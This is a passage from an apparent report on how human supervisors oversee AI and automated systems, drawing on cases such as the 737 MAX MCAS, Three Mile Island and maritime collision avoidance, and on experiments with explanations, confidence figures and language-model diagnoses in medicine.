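- its tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use, including foreseeable misuse, may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
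- where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output, and information to help deployers interpret that output;
- when appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people, and specifications for its input data;
- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it was first assessed;
- the human oversight measures under Article 14;
- the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including software updates;
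- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs.

This covers most of what a supervisor needs. A similar rule for aircraft would probably have required Boeing to describe MCAS in the manual, since Boeing had identified unwanted activation as a hazard and classed it as "major". The list is weaker on faulty inputs. A provider must, when appropriate, describe the data that the system should receive, but no item specifically requires the provider to explain what the system does when it receives something else. The item on changes also covers only those planned in advance, not corrections made after an accident. AESIA recommends that training pay special attention to each new release of the data or the model, which would help fill this gap.

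The instructions are also addressed to the deployer. If a hospital files them in its purchasing department, the radiologist learns nothing from them unless somebody passes on the parts that concern her.

### Documents and practice

Documents work well for facts that a supervisor can use at her own pace, such as the system's purpose, operating limits and accuracy. They are easy to correct and can hold far more than she could remember. They are much less suitable for teaching her to recognise a failure and stop it within seconds. Flight 610's first officer had the right checklist within reach, but he couldn't find it quickly, and he couldn't perform its first steps from memory as he was supposed to. The NTSB cites research showing that emergencies demand extra effort partly because pilots get so little chance to practise for them.

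AESIA's guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The deployer can use the responses to judge who can supervise the system. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could harm a patient.

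Practice has weaknesses. Trainers can simulate only the failures they have thought of, and trainees who expect errors will probably catch more of them than they would on an ordinary shift. A simulation can also leave out the complications of a real failure, as Boeing's did. A radiologist who trains on isolated, obvious misses may not be prepared for a subtle one in a patient with three other injuries. More rehearsal doesn't always help, either. Lion Air's policy was to give pilots extra briefings or rehearsal when they had difficulties, but the first officer's trouble handling the aircraft kept coming back. Skills also fade without use, so supervisors need to repeat the training.

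A sensible programme would therefore teach the facts in writing, then have the supervisor apply them to failures as confusing as real ones. One pathologist in the Google study found it hard to absorb the slides "without seeing how the assistant tools are actually used".

### When nobody reads the manual

One objection is that people don't read long manuals, so adding information could make supervisors less well informed. The Google study gives this some support. Its pathologists received a short summary every week, and almost half still failed to mention the most important advice at the end.

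A fact belongs in the supervisor's short guide if knowing it would change what she does. For example, the guide should include the fact that MCAS restarts after five seconds, but not the name of the company that made the angle-of-attack sensor. The rest can go into a reference manual for superusers and investigators.

However, a manufacturer could misuse this test by ignoring whether pilots can recognise when a procedure applies. Boeing might have argued that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, since they should use the same cutout switches whatever had moved the stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and came with warnings that pointed to other problems, so it didn't look much like a continuous runaway. Two or three sentences could have described this pattern without overloading the manual, though nobody can know whether they would have saved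 flight 610.

Choosing the right facts to give a supervisor also requires knowledge of the supervisor's work. When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another team what inputs a model used, the engineer answered "images and metadata". When they instead asked which inputs the model lacked that a doctor would normally consider, the engineer said it had no information about how the disease had progressed over time. A doctor would want to know about this gap before relying on the model.

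## What a supervisor must see while the system runs

A supervisor learns from training and manuals how a system tends to behave. To decide whether to intervene, she also has to know what it is doing now. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposes three levels of information that a display should give her.

### Three levels of information

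The model builds on Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perception, understanding and projection. Chen and colleagues match each with a level of information about the system. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and planned actions. Level 2 covers its reasons for the plan and the constraints behind it. Level 3 covers the outcome the system predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

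Suppose a navigator in a control centre on shore supervises a cargo ship with no crew. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe) describes such an arrangement, in which remote operators monitor the ship, assist it and take over when necessary. The ship is heading north-east at 12 knots when its collision-avoidance system detects a ferry crossing from the right.

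At level 1, the display shows the ship's position and speed, a symbol for each vessel the system has detected, and the planned manoeuvre, a 30-degree turn to the right in two minutes. This is enough for the navigator to notice an object the system has not detected. If the camera shows a small fishing boat and the chart has no symbol for it, the plan does not allow for the boat.

At level 2, the display shows that the ferry would pass within 0.2 nautical miles if neither vessel turned, that the collision regulations require the ship to give way, and that a shoal rules out a wider turn. The supervisor can then spot a plan based on a false premise, such as if the port dredged the shoal last month and the system still has the old chart.

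At level 3, the display shows the ferry passing 0.9 nautical miles away. A shaded band from 0.5 to 1.3 miles reflects uncertainty about the ferry's speed, and a note gives the assumption that the ferry will hold its course. A navigator who knows that this ferry always turns towards the harbour at the next buoy can see several minutes before the turn that the prediction is wrong.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, suggest a similar display for such a system. It would put boxes around detected objects, label them, mark the collision risks, and highlight the best manoeuvre in terms of fuel, time and safety.

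The levels of Chen's model are separate kinds of information, and a supervisor doesn't always need all three. If the navigator has 20 seconds to accept or reject a turn, the planned action and its predicted outcome may be enough. She can read the reasons for the turn later, when she decides whether to keep using the system in that channel.

#### Showing uncertainty

A bare percentage is a poor way to show uncertainty. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics, and training in how to read them. They cite an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues in which colours and symbols showing the spread of possible outcomes helped people more than the automation's single probability did. Adding the projected flight path to the display did not significantly improve accuracy any further.

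They also advise designers of military systems to show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks when trying to avoid a loss. This advice suits a commander choosing between plans better than a supervisor looking for errors. A navigator who reads that the ship has a 97% chance of passing clear may not look again, but she would be unlikely to ignore a 3% chance of a collision.

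#### Trust that fits the system

Chen and colleagues point out that if a system is unreliable, a good display should lower the supervisor's trust in it. The aim is for her to accept the system's correct outputs and override the wrong ones. They also list an outcome in which she rightly rejects a plan but replaces it with another bad one. The navigator might realise that the ferry is about to turn, take control, and steer onto a real shoal. The display should therefore keep showing the constraints after she overrides the plan.

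### Commands and measurements

Even Level 1 information, the current state of the system, can be wrong if a display shows what the controls ordered instead of what the equipment did. The best-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

After a fault shut down the plant's main water pumps, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve's electrical actuator had power, and it went out because the controls had cut that power to close the valve. Nothing on the panel directly measured whether the valve had closed.

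Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted. The operators also misread a second indirect sign. No instrument showed how much water covered the core, so they relied on the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was rising, so they thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling water.

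Other evidence indicated that the valve was open. The pipe beyond it was hot, but the operators discounted this because the valve had leaked before the accident. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the control panel. An operator could have combined these readings to work out that the valve was open, but the light already seemed to show that it was closed.

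A better display would have shown the command and the measured position side by side, with a warning if they differed for more than a few seconds. The navigator needs the same for the ship's rudder. If the system has ordered 20 degrees of rudder and the rudder hasn't moved, a display that shows only the order will look normal while the ship continues towards the ferry.

A position sensor can fail too, as the angle-of-attack sensors did on the 737 MAX, so the display should also show when a measurement is missing, old or in conflict with another one. If the equipment has no sensor, a label that states exactly what the indicator shows would help. "Close command sent" would have given operators more reason than an unlit lamp to check whether the valve had closed.

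### How many alarms are real

The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Gaube and colleagues include automated warnings among the tools that can support an overseer. Alarms are useful because nobody can watch every reading, but even an accurate alarm can give mostly false warnings.

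Suppose an alarm monitors the ship's sensors, and a failure is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm catches 95% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it goes off in 2% of the checks where there is no failure. This rate is easy to mistake for the share of alarms that are false.

In 100,000 checks, there will be 100 failures, and the alarm will catch 95 of them. It will also go off in 2% of the 99,900 checks where nothing is wrong, which adds 1,998 false alarms. The navigator will therefore hear 2,093 alarms, of which 95, or about 4.5%, are real. In general, if p is the proportion of checks with a failure, h the proportion of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f). The share is low here because healthy checks outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so even a 2% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms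 than real ones.

If an engineer could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2% without changing anything else, there would be about 200 false alarms and 95 real ones, so 32% of alarms would be real. Usually, though, the engineer reduces false alarms by raising the alarm's threshold, which makes it miss some of the weaker signs of failure. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such choices, gives a rough estimate of how many. The table assumes that readings from healthy and failing sensors follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

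| False-alarm rate | Failures caught, out of 100 | Failures missed | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.2% | 79 | 21 | 200 | 28% |
| 0.02% | 56 | 44 | 20 | 74% |

Lowering the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% removes about 1,800 false alarms but adds 16 missed failures, or about 112 false alarms removed for each extra miss. The next step down removes only 180 more false alarms and adds another 23 missed failures, or about 8 for each. The first change might well be worthwhile for a faulty thermometer, but the second would be hard to justify for almost anything dangerous. For the steering gear in a narrow channel, the navigator might reasonably prefer to keep the 2% rate.

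Adding a second, independent detector can offer a better trade-off. If it performs like the original and the navigator is warned only when both sound, the pair will catch about 90 of the 100 failures and produce only 40 false warnings, so 69% of warnings will be real. This depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. If both read the same sensor, or ice covers both at once, most of the benefit disappears.

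People also change how they respond to an alarm based on how accurate it has been. Chen and colleagues, drawing on work by Meyer, distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions when it is silent). A navigator who has investigated 20 false alarms in a row has good reason to comply less with the next one, although it may be real. If the engineer then raises the threshold, a larger share of the alarms will be worth answering, but the alarm will also miss more failures. The navigator should be told about both changes, because she may begin to rely on silence just as it becomes less reliable.

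### Measuring situation awareness

To find out whether a display helps, researchers need to measure what the supervisor knows while she uses it. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens, and asks about the situation. The navigator might have to say where the nearest vessel is, which vessels her ship must give way to, and how close the ferry will come if nobody acts. These questions test her perception, understanding and projection. The experimenter compares her answers with the simulator's record and then resumes the simulation.

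The main advantage of SAGAT is that it doesn't depend on the supervisor's opinion of her own awareness, which can be wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, were mistaken about the valve but would probably have rated their knowledge of it highly. Another common measure, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks participants to rate their own awareness. van de Merwe and colleagues found one experiment that used both measures, in which a more transparent display improved the SAGAT scores but not the SART scores. They suggest that SART may be closer to a measure of confidence.

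Freezing a simulation has drawbacks too. It interrupts the work, and the questions can draw participants' attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. It also tests memory, but a navigator who doesn't remember the ferry's speed may still supervise well if they know where to find it. Some researchers instead ask questions while the screens are still visible and time the answers. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment* avoids questions during the task by recording brain activity and eye movements, an approach that could suit live operations, which can't be paused. But an eye tracker shows only where supervisors looked, not whether they understood what they saw, and it would have recorded that the operators looked at the light.

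### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested Chen's model on people directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan, and the participant decided what to do. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its predictions and their uncertainty.

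In three of the eight missions with each display, outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted, made the agent's recommendation wrong. Participants therefore had to combine the display with their own knowledge, much as the navigator does with the ferry. Their performance and their trust in the agent rose with each level of transparency, but their workload and response times did not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) also reports that participants were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones with the fullest display. This accuracy matters more than the rise in trust, because higher trust would have been a bad sign if participants had also accepted more of the wrong plans.

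The result is encouraging, but the participants were college students, and an agent that fails in three of eight missions keeps people alert. A professional whose system fails once in a thousand cases has much less reason to examine each plan. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again highest with the fullest display, and workload did not rise, but this time participants took longer to respond.

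An experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers used SAGAT-style questions to measure situation awareness more directly. Participants were better at understanding the robot's reasons and predicting its future state when the display included predictions as well as reasons. Seeing the robot's uncertainty too gave no further benefit. The effects were modest, with the type of display explaining roughly 6% of the variation in how well participants understood the robot. Predictions improved their understanding of the reasons perhaps because it is easier to see why a robot is saving fuel when the display shows how little will be left.

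#### The review of 17 experiments

van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed the evidence more widely. They searched for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and early January 2021 that compared more and less transparent displays in safety-critical work, and found 17. Eight of these used Chen's model. The general trend favoured transparency, but the results depended on what the participants had to do.

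When participants responded to a system's proposals, several experiments found that they accepted more of the correct ones and rejected more of the wrong ones. None found that they judged less accurately. Results were also mostly positive when participants supervised a system and could take control. When they only monitored it, the benefits were unclear, partly because few of these experiments measured performance. This is a gap in the evidence, because many supervisors of highly reliable systems spend most of their time monitoring.

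The review provides less evidence about domain expert users than its 17 experiments might suggest. Twelve used students or other people without training in the work. Four used people whom the reviewers counted as experts, but two of those four used ordinary car drivers. Only the licensed nuclear operators and airline pilots were clearly trained for the job. The pilots, who assessed an automated planner's recommendations for diverting aircraft, checked its plans less when the display was more transparent. They may have needed to check less, or they may have assumed that a well-explained plan was correct.

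The nuclear experiments, by Skraaning and Jamieson, show that it matters where the information appears. In two of them, the display showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and dedicated displays and spoken messages gave further information. Operators responded faster to problems, detected more of them and found the work less complex. In a third, a single automated agent ran a whole plant's start-up, and separate screens showed what it was doing. The operators' situation awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators may have struggled to monitor both at once.

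#### The studies with navigators

Van de Merwe later addressed the shortage of experts in his dissertation research, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. He and his colleagues observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know to avoid collisions, then developed displays in workshops with five navigators. The displays arranged the system's reasoning in layers that followed the stages of human information processing.

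van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, report the resulting experiment. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation concludes that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. This is better evidence for real supervisors than another experiment with students, because navigators know which details matter at sea. Still, interpreting prepared traffic situations is much easier than staying ready to intervene through a long, quiet watch.

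### Whether more information overloads the supervisor

All this information could make a supervisor's job harder, because she isn't watching the water while she reads about why the ship acts as it does. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the display, unless the system did some of the calculation for her or combined several facts in one graphic.

The experiments don't support this worry in general. Workload increased in only two of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. One recorded longer looks at the display, and the other found higher scores on the "physical" part of a workload questionnaire, perhaps because there was more text to read. In the others that reported workload, it stayed the same or fell, possibly because supervisors don't have to remember or work out what is already on the screen.

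According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026), people tend to perform best at moderate workloads and make more errors when they have too much or too little to do. Removing information from a quiet display may therefore bring little benefit.

But one more detail can do harm, as Wright and colleagues found in an experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe. Participants guided a convoy while a software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as "1 hour". The reason alone made participants less likely to accept bad recommendations uncritically, and it improved their choice of route without making the work feel harder. When the display also showed the report's age,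 their performance fell back to about where it had been with no reason.

The age of a report matters because fog can clear in an hour. But participants had no good way to tell whether this fog had cleared, so knowing the report's age only gave them something else to be unsure about. A more useful display might have estimated the chance that the fog was still there. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the effect of the reasons depended on the person. Those who reported a greater tendency towards complacency did worse than the others when they saw reasons.

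Users' preferences are an unreliable guide to what helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, found that the interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, but that operators performed better. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey might have removed the uncertainty information.

These results suggest that a designer should worry less about the total amount of information than about whether each item helps the supervisor make a decision and whether she can see it without looking away from the work. For the navigator, the band around the ferry's predicted position belongs on the chart, where she is already looking. A second screen showing the system's calculations as it runs would probably do more harm than good.

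### Choosing which outputs to check

In Chen's model, the supervisor follows one system, or a few vehicles, through a changing situation. Many domain expert users instead receive large batches of finished outputs, such as graded exams or sorted applications, and have time to examine only some of them. They need a display that helps them choose which ones to examine.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in four workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each. That left less than 15 seconds per answer, including time to read the model solution.

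Most participants nevertheless began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this slow and frustrating. One explained that the layout of the answers had led them back into old grading habits. Another found it hard to focus on oversight because they knew so little about the system. If a display doesn't show where the AI tends to fail, the supervisor has no reason to check one answer before another, so it is natural to start at the top and check them all.

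The groups then designed paper mock-ups of the interface they would have liked. All four included ways to sort or group the answers, such as by score or by type. Participants wanted to find unusual answers, answers with no points or full points, and students just below the pass mark. Three groups asked for an indication of how confident the AI was. Some removed the "accept" button for individual answers because it made them feel obliged to decide on every one. One group separated finding errors from correcting them so that users wouldn't slip back into grading.

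These ideas are plausible, but the study collected preferences and did not test whether the mock-ups helped anyone catch more errors. Sorting by confidence is particularly risky, because if the AI gives a wrong grade with high confidence, the answer goes to the bottom of the list, where the supervisor may never see it. Participants also expected the AI to do worse on extreme scores, which may not be true of a given system. A safer interface would let the supervisor start with the doubtful and borderline answers and then check a random sample of the rest. If she found several errors in that sample, she would know to stop relying on the sorting.

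## What a supervisor needs to judge a single output

After a supervisor has chosen an output to check, she has to decide whether it is right. For example, a radiologist reviewing a flagged head scan has the image, the patient's history and the tool's report of a probable bleed, and she can accept or override the tool's answer.

### Checking one answer

The radiologist first forms her own view of the case. Suppose the tool flags a bright spot as a fresh bleed, but she thinks it is a harmless calcification. She compares her view with the output, sees that they disagree, and looks for evidence she would expect to find if she were right but not if the tool were. A scan from two years ago could provide it, since a calcification would probably have been there already and a fresh bleed would not. If the old scan shows the same spot, she overrides the tool.

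Disagreeing with the tool gives the radiologist a good reason to fetch the old scan, but on its own it is a poor reason to override. Overriding without looking for more evidence can easily make things worse. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases, the radiologist alone is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases with two possible answers, they will disagree 220 times, with the tool right in 135 of these cases and the radiologist in 85. If she overrode the tool at every disagreement, she would be wrong in most of those cases, and she would be right in 85% of cases overall, the same as without the tool.

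In the other 780 cases the radiologist and the tool agree, and they are right in 765 of them, or 98%. That is more accurate than either is alone, but it depends on the radiologist forming her own view, because her agreement gives no extra evidence if she has just gone along with the tool.

### When overriding helps

When a system chooses between two answers, such as bleed or no bleed, an override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If a supervisor overrides w wrong answers and r right ones, the number of correct answers changes by w − r. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the supervisor overrides.

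If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, a supervisor who corrects 8 of its 10 errors and spoils 6 right answers raises the score to 90 + 8 − 6 = 92. The system is wrong in 8 of her 14 overrides, or 57%. A supervisor who corrects 4 errors and spoils 9 right answers leaves the score at 90 + 4 − 9 = 85, lower than with no supervisor. The system is wrong in 4 of her 13 overrides, or 31%.

The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. When a system is right 90% of the time, a supervisor has to override wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides right ones. The first supervisor overrides 80% of the errors and about 7% of the right answers, a ratio of 12. The second overrides 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4. For a system with accuracy a, the ratio has to exceed a ÷ (1 − a), so at 99% accuracy it has to exceed 99. A supervisor who helped last year could do harm after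 an update, even if she is just as good at her job.

When there are more than two possible answers, the supervisor also has to find the right replacement. A dermatologist may see that a rash isn't psoriasis and then choose a wrong diagnosis from the four others. Suppose she overrides w wrong outputs and r right ones, and finds the right answer for a proportion c of the wrong ones. The net gain in correct answers is cw − r, which is positive only if the system was wrong in more than 1 ÷ (1 + c) of the cases she overrode. For c = 0.6, that is 62.5%.

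These sums treat all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If missing a bleed does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan, the radiologist should override "no bleed" whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 11. Her patients will be better off, even though most of those overrides will be wrong and her accuracy will fall.

A supervisor can't count w and r while she is deciding, so she has to estimate whether the system is likely to be wrong this time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for judging people's reliance on AI by this estimate instead of by how the case turned out. Its example is a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A radiologist can also consider whether the output is positive or negative. If she knows the tool rarely raises a false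 alarm but often misses thin bleeds, she can accept its positive results fairly readily and spend her time on the negative ones.

### The kinds of help on offer

Designers have tried several ways to help an expert with this estimate. The table shows how each might look to the radiologist.

| Kind of help | What she might see | What she can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | "Bleed, 62%" | How carefully to look | It gives her nothing to check, and a tool can be confidently wrong |
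| Highlighted inputs | A coloured patch over part of the scan | Whether the tool relied on a sensible region | A tool can misread a sensible region |
| Similar past cases | Three older scans with confirmed diagnoses | Whether this scan resembles cases with known answers | The tool chooses which cases count as similar |
| Stated reasons | A paragraph arguing for a bleed | Individual claims that she can test | A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer |
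| Evidence she can check independently | The same patient's scan from two years ago | Whether the spot is new | It takes time, and often no such evidence exists |

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 62% of the outputs marked "62%" are right. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated until someone corrects them. Highlights and confidence figures describe the tool, whereas the old scan is evidence about the patient. Fok and Weld's argument centres on this difference.

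### Making an answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI model is used to determine whether a path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the model draws its path, she can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the good paths and works only on the mazes where the model failed, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the model is worse at mazes than she is. A formal proof that a computer can check has the same advantage to a greater degree.

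Even in the maze, the check is one-sided. A path that crosses a wall shows that the model's explanation is wrong, but another path might still exist. Fok and Weld also expect one path to help little in deciding which of three exits is nearest, because the person would need to compare the shortest path to each.

The same form of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader doesn't need to read further. But if a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

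Highlights can occasionally expose a bad answer, for example by showing that a lung cancer tool relied on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because a system often makes a mistake for a plausible reason, so nothing looks odd. A system can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a person who rejects the answer introduces an error. Even if she is right to be suspicious, she still has to solve the case from scratch.

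To support their claim, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24, they judged that the explanation did not allow people to verify the answer. The person and the AI together failed to outperform the better of the two alone in 21 of those 24, and in the other three the pair also succeeded without the explanation. In the remaining five, they judged that the explanation did allow verification, and the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and it is easier to decide that an explanation "allows verification" when the result is already known. The five successes also came from tasks such as mazes and quiz questions, which are very different from reading a head scan.

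The argument is still persuasive for professional work if verification is a matter of degree. The old scan makes it much easier to check whether the radiologist is right, though it doesn't prove it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check.

For judging a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it less important that an explanation faithfully describes how the system reached its answer, though many researchers would disagree. If a model says that a maze can be solved and draws a path through it, the supervisor can check the path even if the model guessed the answer first and drew the path afterwards. A superuser looking for faults in the model, such as an engineer, does need a faithful account, so the engineer and a radiologist may need different explanations of the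 same output.

### Experiments before language models

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. This made the test fairer than many earlier experiments, in which the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted text or written reasons.

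On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided participants 82%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence figure reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either, even when a researcher had written them by hand. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, participants who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those errors anyway.

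The participants were crowd workers, who had no professional knowledge to check a persuasive explanation against. Clinicians might do better, and *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. A randomly chosen group of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions. Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a deliberately biased one.

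| What the clinicians saw | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Accurate model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-rays. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. An explanation should expose a flaw this obvious, since clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, but some still diagnosed pneumonia. With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may help modestly, though probably not enough to offset the harm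 from the biased predictions.

Jabbour, the first author, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a small experiment that also gives little support to highlights. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which areas had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant.

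*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

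Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, and about the birds 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain why their corrections improved on the AI's accuracy with birds but reduced it with hotel reviews. If they are right, training in the work may improve a supervisor's overrides more than any explanation would, at least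 until the system becomes better at the work than she is.

The average was also worse for tasks where people chose between fixed options than for tasks where they created something. A radiologist deciding between "bleed" and "no bleed" is choosing between fixed options.

### Trials with language models

The earlier results might not hold for language models, which can give reasons in ordinary prose, answer objections and cite sources. In the first well-known trial, published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). *AI Consilium* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4. The physicians with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, and the others 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians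 without it. In a later trial on managing patients' care, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, GPT-4 did raise physicians' scores, but they took longer and did not automatically outperform the model.

Unlike these two trials, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different explanations. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from images and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw the reasons were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

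The stated reasons may not explain all of this advantage, because GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step: it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for this difference. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but this excluded many of the cases in which help could make a difference.

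When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed it 30% of the time. Those who saw the bare diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. So the reasons did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. Radiologists who saw the list of five did much worse, following a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The paper suggests that a list can look complete and discourage people from thinking of anything else. This result is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one.

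#### Citations as evidence

Fok and Weld's argument implies that citations should help a doctor more than reasons do, because the doctor can read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

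Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the benefit and the harm both depended on whether the citations seemed to support the answer.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
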